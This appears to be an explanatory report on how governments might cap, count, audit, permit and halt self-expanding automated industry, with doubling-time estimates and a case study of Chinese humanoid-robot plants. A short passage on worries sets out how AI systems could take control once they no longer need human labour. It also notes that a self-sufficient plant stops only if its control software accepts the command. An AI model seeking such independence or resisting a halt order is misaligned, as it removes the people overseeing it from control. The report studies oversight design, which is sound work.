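# Governing Self-Expanding Automated Production: Budgets, Accounting, Permits and Audits

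## What self-expanding production is and how it could be controlled

A self-expanding production system is a group of machines whose output includes more machines of the kinds that make up the group. Part of what it produces goes back into production, so its capacity can compound with little human labour. No factory in 2026 comes close to this, because every plant that builds robots still depends on people and outside suppliers, usually heavily on both.

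Space engineers have considered self-expanding production for decades. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), a report on a 1980 summer study, contains a plan for a lunar factory that would build more factories out of Moon soil. More recently, the idea has appeared in forecasts about artificial intelligence, because software that could do most human work could presumably also run mines, refineries and assembly lines. If that happened, governments would face unfamiliar questions about how large an industrial system may become, how fast it may grow, and who can stop it.

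### Copying machines and automated factories

A factory could replicate itself even if none of the machines inside it could, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) points out. A lathe cannot make a lathe, but a lathe, a foundry, a motor-winding machine and an assembly robot might make one together. Self-expanding production therefore does not require the single machine of the popular picture, which builds a complete copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined such a machine in the mid-twentieth century. It would pick parts out of a "sea" of spares, join them into a duplicate and copy its own instruction tape into the result.

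Self-expanding production can involve many factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how quickly automated industry might grow, describes an array of machines spread over a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) drops the word "self-replicator" from its lunar plan because a replicator keeps all its parts in one place, whereas real industries specialise and trade. In that plan, a single laboratory could house all the lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and ship the chips to every other site. An inspector looking for a robot that copies itself would miss such a network, so regulators need to count the whole network, which may have several owners and cross several borders.

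Ordinary automation can also be confused with self-expanding production. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.664 million industrial robots at work worldwide, according to Robotics 24/7's *Wilder X unveils a proposed machine-side governance boundary for physical AI*. The great majority of them make or move something other than robots. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex, begun in 1918, turned ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines, fields and plantations into finished vehicles. Although it was highly self-reliant, it made cars, tractors and a few naval submarine chasers, not more factories like itself.

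In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) express the difference in two equations, given here without a feedback factor that both share. In "Direct" growth, a stock of machines X follows dX/dt = q, where q is a rate that factories and investors set from outside. In "Replicative" growth, the stock follows dX/dt = rX because existing machines help make new ones, so the yearly increase rises with the stock. Today's humanoid robots fall under Direct growth, since nobody needs an existing humanoid to build another.

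The boundary of self-expanding production is harder to draw in practice than in the equations. Gershenson and Čejková (2021) wrote in *Artificial life* that factories in which robots construct robots had never existed outside fiction. Yet the Japanese company Fanuc opened a plant in 1981 where robots made robots with very few people present, and planned to enlarge it with some of its own products. That plant failed commercially. In its 1998 successor, robots again assembled robots, from parts that people supplied. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the work robots must do for a factory to count. Regulation is also difficult because a robot factory can move towards self-expansion without changing any of its machines, by sending its robots to its own next plant instead of to customers.

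### One turn of the loop

*The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, describes the whole cycle. In his account, people make the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way. The robots then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, which build chip plants and data centres. The cycle has five steps, and people or outside firms take part in each.

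Production starts with mining, where excavators can already do much of the digging, but someone has to be on hand when one of them jams. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee discuss this problem in their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee argues that a robot may do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person for the remaining 1 per cent, and that this person must be physically at the mine, in Chile for example.

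Refining comes next. Making steel takes iron ore, coal and electricity, and the electricity generally comes from a grid that somebody else runs. The third step is making parts. Frames, gears and castings are routine, but chips need very pure quartz, silicon wafers, lithography machines and, according to Lee, thousands of specialists in Taiwan whose knowledge of particular machines nobody has fully written down.

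The next step is to assemble the robots. Freitas and Merkle found in 2004 that workers still did most of the work of wiring, mounting optics and fitting sensors by hand, and that engineers had to design and debug most robotic assembly lines one product at a time. Finally, the new robots have to build the next plant, which requires concrete, machine tools, a power connection and a site. All five steps also require repairs. Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. A fleet of such robots would use its output to maintain itself.

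Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring how much a sector depends on human work by how far its output would fall if every person were removed. In every major sector the drop would always have been 100 per cent, even in farming with tractors and combine harvesters. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, from miners to power-station crews, and would like somebody to do a proper count.

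### Closure and imported critical parts

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system makes for itself, from 0 to 100 per cent. In the NASA study, the practical tests of closure are whether the system can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible* states that a factory at 100 per cent closure has to make every component of itself and also all the tools that make those components.

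An imported critical part is a component that the system needs to grow but cannot make, so its supplier can limit growth. Suppose a plant has 1,000 robots, each able to build one more robot a year. The plant makes 95 per cent of every robot. The other 5 per cent is a control module from an outside firm, which ships 1,000 modules a year. In the first year the plant builds 1,000 robots and the stock doubles to 2,000. In the second year the robots could build 2,000 more, but the firm still ships only 1,000 modules. After five years the plant has 6,000 robots, compared with the 32,000 it would have had with unlimited modules.

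If the supplier raised shipments by 10 per cent a year, the number of robots built each year would also rise by 10 per cent, even if the plant could build more. Making more of everything else would not help. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of long-term settlement in space, includes this limit in its growth conditions, under which surplus steel cannot replace missing actuators (the motors and joints that move a machine) or electronics.

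At 95 per cent closure by weight, each imported tonne supports 20 tonnes of new machines. But if closure stays the same, imports have to double every time production doubles. Metzger and colleagues calculated that a growing lunar industry would, within a few decades, need so many chips from Earth that launching them would cost too much, despite their small size. They proposed raising closure in stages, importing whole machines at first, then boxes of electronics, then only the chips, and finally making the chips on the Moon. An operator on Earth would also have reason to replace imports, especially if the supplier were being used to limit the operator's growth. Control through an imported part is therefore likely to weaken with time, and an authority that relies on it should expect the operator to be working on a replacement.

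The percentages also depend on what one measures. Freitas and Merkle call the imports "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which humans cannot make for themselves. Microelectronics are usually listed first, because producing a few ounces of chips takes tons of equipment. A system could make 99 per cent of a robot by weight but a much smaller share of it by cost.

People who expect rapid growth disagree about whether chips would hold it back. In a comment on *The AI industrial explosion*, a detailed 2026 analysis of the machines and materials that growth would require, one reader argued that advanced chip production could plausibly be the main bottleneck. The author replied that it makes up too small a share of the necessary equipment. That reply addresses expense, but a shortage of even an inexpensive part can halt production. Another reader raised what seems a stronger objection to the bottleneck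 theory, that makers could expand output of older, simpler chips far more easily than output of the most advanced ones. A supplier's power to limit growth depends on how well the second-best part would work and how many of the best ones the operator has stockpiled.

### The hope and the worries

The main hope is material abundance. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and thinks a fully automated economy could reach that level within a decade or so. Forethought mentions the relief of hunger and disease. These hopes are plausible, since cheap physical labour would make goods such as houses cheaper, but it is unclear who would receive the abundance. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that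 fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and shrink the share of income that goes to workers, while wages themselves could rise or fall.

The most serious worry is loss of human control. An AI system that turned against people today would still need them to keep its power stations and chip plants running. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra treats the end of that dependence as a milestone, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. Cotra adds that AI could take effective control earlier, while people still did key physical jobs. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a safety group for robotics, also list a slower route, in which pervasive automation gradually leaves people without influence. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Much of that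 gap concerns the last few per cent of human work, and a system can become very large while people still do that work.

Power can become concentrated without any machine disobeying, and perfectly obedient robots make this worse. Binder argues that rulers have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has kept governments answerable. A state whose factories run and arm themselves could do without both. "Full automation could make every state a petrostate," Binder writes. A country that started first might also build an industrial and military lead that other countries could not close.

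Environmental damage is the most familiar worry. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, but coal and gas could power growth for much longer, so the limit on burning them is the damage to the climate. Relying on solar and nuclear power would slow expansion without ending it, and mines, waste heat and pollution would grow along with the factories.

### Four instruments and the power to halt

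Governments that have tried to manage productive capacity have repeatedly used four instruments. One is a capacity budget, a ceiling that an authority sets in advance on the machines, materials, energy or output that a system may use or reach. It can stop expansion only if the operator declares it or someone else counts it. One version needs no official on site because the limit is part of the production plan. In a layout from the NASA study, the first lunar factory builds three copies and then switches to making goods. Its copies do the same, and the plan stops after three generations of copies, with 40 units (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). The limit on generations ends the growth, since a limit of three copies per factory would still let each generation be three times as large as the last. A budget can also apply to imports alone, which may be the easiest number to check for a system at 95 per cent closure.

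The ledger is a running count of a plant's machines and materials. The current stock should equal the opening stock plus what the plant makes and receives, minus what it ships and scraps. A plant that began the year with 400 robots, made 100, received 20, shipped 70 and scrapped 10 should have 440. A ledger can prevent operators from losing track of machines through carelessness, but it cannot stop them from recording false figures that add up.

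In an audit, someone other than the operator checks the ledger against physical evidence. If the auditor finds 415 robots where the ledger lists 440, then 25 are missing and may be at a second plant. Audits can expose a false ledger, but they don't cover sites the auditors don't know about, and they come too late if the plant has doubled since the last visit.

An expansion permit is official approval that an operator must obtain before building or starting new capacity. A permit system can stop an openly planned plant before it is built, but not a secret one. It also does little to prevent an operator from getting more output from a plant that is already approved.

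The power to halt production makes all four enforceable. Finding that twenty-five robots are missing has little effect unless somebody can order the line to stop and enforce the order. Fines are a poor substitute because the owner of a plant that keeps doubling can pay last year's penalty out of this year's growth. Besides issuing a legal order, the authority can halt production physically by having the electricity cut or telling the supplier to withhold the control modules. The NASA designers specified that outsiders could override a factory's control functions at any time. As closure rises, though, the physical means of stopping a plant disappear one by one. A plant that makes its own power and chips stops only if its operators comply, its control software accepts the command, or somebody sends in people to stop it.

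### Why the evidence comes from elsewhere

No country has a legal regime for self-expanding production systems as a class. Existing rules mostly concern how robots behave around people. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* lists one international standard for personal-care robots, another for two-legged robots in industrial workplaces and a third for the cybersecurity of networked industrial machines. None of these standards would prevent a robot from building more robots. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (2026) also deals with putting robots to work safely. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported from a summit in Singapore that AI in robots and infrastructure creates risks that existing AI frameworks were not designed to manage, and that speakers there wanted continuous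 testing instead of one-time certification.

Binder doubts that restraint would last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the place that allowed it would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This is a serious objection, but past government controls on industry offer some evidence against which to judge it. Governments have rationed steel, copper and aluminium in wartime, counted centrifuges in Iran, capped smelters in China, required permits for factory expansions in the United States and banned a family of industrial gases worldwide. Some of these efforts worked and others had serious gaps. In every case people had to decide to build each new plant, which gave officials more time than a self-expanding system might allow.

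## How fast automated industry could grow, and what that means for inspection

An inspector who visits a robot plant once a year needs to know how large the plant could be by the next visit, which depends mainly on its doubling time. No one has observed a self-expanding production system double, so the estimates come from prices, industrial accounts and population models. Analysts who assume full automation mostly estimate a doubling time of one to three years. Economists who doubt that full automation is coming expect growth only slightly faster than today's.

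### Estimates from factory accounts and robot prices

In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect industry to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who wear phones or other sensors so that software can watch and advise them. They guess that this could make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that people leaving office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these gains would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level. The calculation leaves out the extra steel, electricity and factory space that tenfold output would need.

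Robots then take over the physical work and start to multiply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of factory equipment annually could double in a year. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, because robots can work through the night and AI might run the plants better.

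Davidson and Hadshar's other method starts from wages. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace could do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The doubling time would be longer, because a robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of its factory, which might make robots for ten years. Doubling the number of robots every year would require building a second factory within the year and covering its full cost. They therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries add to the price.

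Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at about a year in their main text, but conclude in an appendix that it would be "on the order of a few years". By comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. They also expect growth to speed up with experience. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the robot stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

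In the final stage, nanotechnology, they suggest that tiny machines might double in number in days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they are weak evidence about factories, which need complex facilities such as chip plants to reproduce.

### Input-output analysis

Binder uses much more detailed accounts, based on input-output analysis, which records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder takes the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into further expansion.

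*The AI industrial explosion*, Binder's longer technical account, describes the steps. The tables show how much steel, power and so on each industry uses up per dollar of output. Other statistics show what buildings and machines it needs and how fast they wear out. Output minus materials and replacements leaves a surplus for new capacity. For the whole economy to grow steadily at a rate g, the surplus of each product has to match what all the industries need for their expansion:

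(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Per dollar of output, A gives the goods each industry uses up, D gives the equipment it has to replace, and B gives the buildings and machines it needs. John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Growth is easy to calculate when there is only one product. Suppose a factory worth $100 million makes $80 million of machinery a year. It uses up $10 million of that machinery and uses another $10 million to replace machinery that has worn out. The remaining $60 million enlarges the factory by 60 per cent a year. If growth is continuous, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 14 months.

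The doubling times below come from the growth rates that *The AI industrial explosion* gives for the real tables. Each row adds a complication to the row above. The right-hand column shows the doubling times if plants run around the clock except for maintenance.

| Assumption | Doubling time, plants run as today | Doubling time, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
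| Firms pay for robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New buildings take six months to become useful, equipment one month | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The last row uses a standard economic model of saving. In the shorter essay, Binder gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, and well under two years for one that reinvests everything but has to wait for construction.

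Robots themselves have little effect on these results. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing workers at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy takes about a year to double, because robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent of its output. Most of the work is in producing buildings, machinery and metal. Doubling times are similar in other rich countries. Across the United States and 15 others with usable data, the average with free labour is about 1.3 years, and Germany has the longest, at 1.8.

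These speeds assume an economy that has already reorganised itself to grow. Construction and machinery account for 37 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States today. The second part of *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that energy production would take four to five years to double after full automation, and roughly half as long to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year, which Binder finds broadly comparable with the research group Epoch AI's projections of humanoid production. Output of machinery and metals would double within months. An authority looking for early signs of expansion should watch orders for machine tools, since electricity use might look ordinary for years.

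### The reproduction number

A doubling time describes a system that is already growing. Zaccone and colleagues ask when a stock of humanoid robots could sustain itself at all. Their answer is a reproduction number, the number of new robots that each existing robot helps to make over its service life:

P = (r/δ)·exp(Ka)

Each working robot helps to make r new robots a year. The retirement rate δ is the share of robots that wear out each year, so the average service life is 1/δ years. The stock a is in billions of robots, and K describes how the robots' productivity changes as the stock grows. The stock grows without any outside production if P is above 1, but if P is below 1, robots retire faster than they replace themselves.

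Zaccone and colleagues give an example in which robots last ten years, so δ is 0.1, and K is zero. If each robot helps to make 0.13 robots a year, P is 1.3 and the stock is self-expanding, but it grows at only 3 per cent a year and takes 23 years to double. For the stock to double every year with the same service life, each robot would have to help make about 0.79 robots a year, which is a P of nearly 8. Inspectors should therefore not treat P = 1 as an emergency in itself.

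Long-run growth depends on the sign of K. If K is negative, perhaps because good sites run out, P falls as the stock grows, and growth stops when P reaches 1. With an r of 0.13 and a K of −0.1, the stock would settle at about 2.6 billion robots. If K is positive, each addition makes the other robots more productive, and growth accelerates until some shortage outside the model stops it. A positive K can also produce a critical stock. With an r of 0.09 and a K of 0.1, a stock below about 1.05 billion robots would dwindle to nothing without outside production, and a larger one would grow at an accelerating rate. A capacity budget below that critical size would provide a safety margin, because robots that escaped control could not sustain their numbers.

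Nobody knows where any such threshold lies. Humanoid robots do not yet contribute measurably to building other humanoids, so there are no data from which to estimate r or K. Zaccone and colleagues fitted the conventional part of their model, in which people organise production, to forecasts rather than observed data. They took the shape of a Morgan Stanley scenario for the United States and scaled it to a billion robots worldwide in 2050. They then calculated the r that would let robots match the human population by 2100 under 4,096 combinations of uncertain assumptions. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.34 and depended most on service life.

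They recommend measuring production, retirements, working hours, resource use and the share of robot manufacturing that robots do. A good ledger would already include much of this. But a single r covers mining, chipmaking and assembly, so a plant could have a calculated P above 1 only because outside firms kept sending it chips. Inspectors would also need to know the plant's closure, meaning how much of what it needs it makes itself.

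### Reasons to expect slower growth

Binder's calculation begins after full automation, and Binder accepts that most economists may be right to predict slow growth if full automation never happens. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal little about how likely it is. That is fair, and the likelihood depends mostly on how many tasks machines can take over, and when.

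The economists Jones and Tonetti expect AI to speed up growth very slowly. They estimate that output will be only 4 per cent higher in 2040, and 19 per cent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. They attribute this to "weak links", their term for tasks that hold back the rest because more of one task cannot make up for too little of another. A factory with unlimited welding but too few electricians still ships few products. Their history of American business supports the idea. They calculate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines continuing to improve. The forecast is less certain than the history because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation will proceed, and they warn that their numbers are likely to change.

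Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That is more than four doublings, enough to overwhelm many inspection systems. The reply works well for jobs that people can learn quickly, but less well for those of the chip specialists in Taiwan whom Lee described, because a laid-off driver cannot replace such a specialist within a year or two.

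Physical work may also resist automation for much longer than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which computers take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The gap follows from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing and that the supply of computing grows by 22 per cent a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to 23. Binder argues that physical work is not much harder to automate than cognitive work, since human operators have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery. Those machines were strong and precise enough, and lacked only a mind to control them. This seems a better argument about hardware than about control, because a robot still has to cope with a jammed excavator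 as well as a person does.

Even useful robots may spread slowly. *Silicon Valley sees America's factories as AI's next proving ground* (2026), a report from the City University of New York's journalism school, describes a shop with four machinists that makes aluminium boat anchors. "I don't see robots walking around here," the shop's representative said. Binder thinks slow adoption would only delay rapid growth, and points out that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Small workshops may also be a poor guide to how fast automated industry could grow, because a company could build its own automated plants without persuading any workshop to adopt robots.

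Construction delays are harder to overcome. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Companies can start long projects before they need the output, so one that expects to need eight times as much ore in three years can start enough mines now. But unfinished projects still slow growth by tying up machines and materials that could otherwise be producing more. Binder's tables stop at two-year delays. If every building and machine took five years to become useful, the same formula would give a doubling time of about three years, compared with less than one year without delays.

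Slow permitting might limit growth less than slow construction would. Waiting for approval ties up little equipment, so an operator who applied years ahead could keep growing at almost the same speed. To slow expansion, an authority would have to refuse some applications or limit how many it approved.

Yearly inspections will be ample for decades if Jones and Tonetti are right, but if Binder is right, inspectors could see a few years of slow growth and then doublings every year or two. An authority does not have to decide in advance who is right, as long as it keeps measuring how fast the plants are growing.

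### Growth during an official delay

The oversight lag is the time from a change in the plant to an effective official response. It includes noticing the change, checking it, deciding what to do and enforcing the decision. If the lag is L and the doubling time is T, capacity grows during the lag by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

How much automated industry grows during an inspection lag depends on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time. If industry doubles every 12 months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, during an 18-month lag. If it doubles every month, a lag of only three months allows it to grow by a factor of 2^3, or 8.

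| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 20 months | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times | 262,144 times |

Any real plant would run out of materials before reaching the bottom right-hand figure, so it is not a forecast. But it does show why rules that suit yearly doubling could not work with monthly doubling.

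Officials cannot always act quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how institutions might cope with very rapid change, gives the example of America's drug regulator, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. A month's delay would let a plant grow by 6 per cent if it doubled every year, or by 100 per cent if it doubled every month.

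An authority can allow for its slowness by acting early. To keep a plant below a ceiling C, it has to start its response when capacity reaches C/2^(L/T), where L is the authority's lag and T is the plant's doubling time. With a ceiling of 10,000 robots, an 18-month lag and capacity that doubles every year, it would have to act at about 3,500 robots. Many operators would object to enforcement at 35 per cent of the legal limit, so shortening the lag is probably easier than defending early enforcement.

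Official delay does much less harm while the supply of an imported critical part limits a plant's growth. The plant in the earlier example received 1,000 control modules a year. Once those modules limit its growth, it adds 1,500 robots during an 18-month delay, however large it has become.

### Hidden plants and the time between inspections

Suppose an operator keeps to its capacity budget at a declared plant and also runs a hidden one with a fraction e of the declared capacity. If the hidden plant doubles every T, it catches up after:

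T·log2(1/e)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. A hidden plant with 1 per cent of the declared capacity needs 6.6 doublings to reach that capacity, which takes 6.6 years if it doubles every year, or 11 years if it doubles every 20 months. A plant with 0.1 per cent needs 10 doublings. Making the hidden plant ten times smaller therefore adds only 3.3 doublings. The 25 robots missing from the earlier ledger of 440 would need slightly more than four doublings.

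A strict ceiling makes this problem worse. If both plants grew equally fast, the hidden one would stay at 1 per cent of the declared one's capacity. If the authority let declared capacity double every three years while the hidden plant doubled every year, the hidden plant would take about ten years to catch up, instead of 6.6 under a strict ceiling. Permitting some growth therefore gives inspectors more time to detect cheating, although it also means more robots in total.

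The formula assumes that the hidden plant can grow as fast as a complete economy. A small plant would have trouble doing that because it would lack its own steelworks and chip factory, and buying steel and chips might reveal the plant. But an operator could keep sending it robots from the declared plant, which would make it grow faster than it could through its own production alone.

Inspections have to find a hidden plant before it becomes too large. Let f be the largest hidden capacity that the authority will tolerate, as a fraction of declared capacity, and let I be the time between inspections. A plant that is just too small to detect at one inspection grows by a factor of 2^(I/T) before the next. Inspectors therefore have to be able to detect:

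e ≤ f·2^(−I/T)

Suppose a declared plant has a ceiling of 10,000 robots, and the authority will tolerate at most 500 hidden ones, or 5 per cent. If inspections are yearly and the number of robots doubles every year, inspectors have to be able to find a hidden plant of 250 robots. If the number doubled every three months instead, they would have to be able to find a hidden plant of 31 robots.

Finding the plant does not stop it, so the response time counts too. Adding the lag to the interval gives e ≤ f·2^(−(I+L)/T). If officials need six months to act, yearly inspections and yearly doubling require them to find 177 robots instead of 250. Turned around, the formula gives the longest safe interval:

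I = T·log2(f/e) − L

Suppose inspectors can reliably find any hidden plant once it has 100 robots, which is 1 per cent of declared capacity, and officials then need six months to act. To stop a plant before it passes 500 robots, inspectors could leave 22 months between inspections if its capacity doubled every year, but they would have to inspect every month if it doubled every three months. If the doubling time fell below about 2.6 months, no schedule would work, because even a plant found on the day it reached 100 robots would pass 500 before officials could stop it.

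An inspection interval that is safe at first may become too long as growth speeds up. Suppose the doubling time starts at 12 months and halves after every three doublings, which is in the middle of Forethought's range. The longest safe interval would fall from 22 months to 8 months after three years, and to one month after four and a half years. Nine months later, plants would be doubling every six weeks, and inspectors would have to find a hidden plant and officials stop it within three and a half months after it reached 100 robots.

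## Robot factories in 2026 and China's register of humanoid robots

In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in the southern city of Liuzhou and announced that robots there were building robots. Robots do some of the jobs in the plant, but people work beside them, and most or all of the parts come from elsewhere. A few months earlier, China had begun giving every humanoid robot an identity code, the closest any country has come to a ledger of such machines.

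### What the robots do at Liuzhou

The plant started production on 12 September, according to *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), a report from the Chinese car-industry news service Gasgoo. UBTECH plans to make more than 10,000 industrial humanoids a year at the 14,000-square-metre plant. Two of the company's models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, work there with human operators, unstacking deliveries, stacking pallets, and loading and carrying materials.

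Other machines help with assembly. 曹 (2026), in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, describes driverless carts, rotating workbenches, robot arms designed to work next to people, and power-assisted manipulators, which are lifting devices that a worker usually steers. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests. Software that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules the work, distributes materials and monitors quality.

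Descriptions of the plant give less detail about its workers. Xpert.Digital, an industry blog, describes a comparable plant in Foshan where engineers adjust the workstations, wire delicate electronics by hand and clamp finished robots into their test rigs. Freitas and Merkle found people doing much the same wiring and fitting in 2004, and the Liuzhou plant probably needs people for this work too. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

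Production at the Liuzhou plant would stop without people, but output would hardly fall without the humanoids, because people with forklifts could take over their work. The plant's closure is probably close to zero, since none of these accounts mentions it making motors, gears, batteries or chips. Robots' share of the assembly work is higher, but nobody has published a figure.

Without that figure, it is easy to calculate a misleading reproduction number. Suppose 100 humanoids work at Liuzhou and the plant makes 10,000 a year. Each working robot would seem to produce 100 new ones a year, or 1,000 over a ten-year service life. But if the humanoids did only a thousandth of all the work behind each new robot, from mining to testing, the reproduction number would be 1. An authority could therefore get almost any result by changing the share it assumes.

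The plant could also make many more robots than its planned 10,000 a year. The line can finish a robot every ten minutes, so 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. Running around the clock at that pace, it would make more than 52,000 a year, if parts and test equipment kept up. If an expansion permit covered only the building, the plant could therefore increase output fivefold without a new permit. For now, demand is a tighter limit. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, less than a fifth of the plant's planned rate.

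### How quickly new robot factories can open

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimates of robot production. It estimates that about 16,000 humanoids were made worldwide in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from a tiny base and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Factories also made about 570,000 robot arms that year, but output of arms doubles only around every eight years.

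These figures describe ordinary factories that people run. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots helping to build more robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are at work. They are therefore estimating how fast conventional industry could supply the first large stock of robots.

The first delay in expanding robot production is building new plants. A robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and could take as little as six to nine, but takes two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing car plant is much faster than building a new factory. Ford converted a factory in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Denain and Rivière think a full refit for robots could take six to ten months. A permit system that applied only to new buildings would not cover these conversions.

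Large-scale production would be hard to hide. Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by the American company Agility, which makes 150 to 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000 with 500 staff. Assuming it reaches 60 per cent of that target, they calculate that a plant can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take some 110 million square feet of factory space, about 20 times the size of Tesla's Texas factory, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

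Inspectors can use the same density to roughly check an operator's declared capacity from an aerial photograph. For a building the size of the Liuzhou plant, it implies about 13,600 robots a year, which is reasonably close to UBTECH's plan. The method would fail for a plant that ran day and night or had an unusually compact layout, so inspectors would also need to know how many parts entered the plant.

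### Why reducers are the scarcest part

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each major robot component with the number one robot needs, and found that high-precision reducers would run out first.

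For planetary reducers, which robots use in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, the calculation is:

3,000,000 made per year ÷ 6 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids per year

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same ceiling. The table shows all three types. The number of strain wave gears per robot can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Type of reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
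|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | about 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

A ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the output in 2025. The true ceiling is lower, because the calculation assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world. Other components limit production less. The supply of torque sensors would allow 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors would allow about 4.5 million. Factories make so many cameras, bearings and batteries that robots would barely affect those markets.

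Robot design could raise or lower the ceiling. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But warehouse work and light manufacturing do not require such hands, and better software has often let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

### Reducers as a point of control

Precision reducers have several of the qualities an authority would want in an imported critical part. Every current design needs them, specialist firms make them, and inspectors can count them. At full planned capacity, the Liuzhou plant would use about 60,000 planetary reducers a year by Epoch's count, or about 2 per cent of world output. If suppliers could sell the plant no more than that, it could make at most about 10,000 robots a year, however many shifts it ran.

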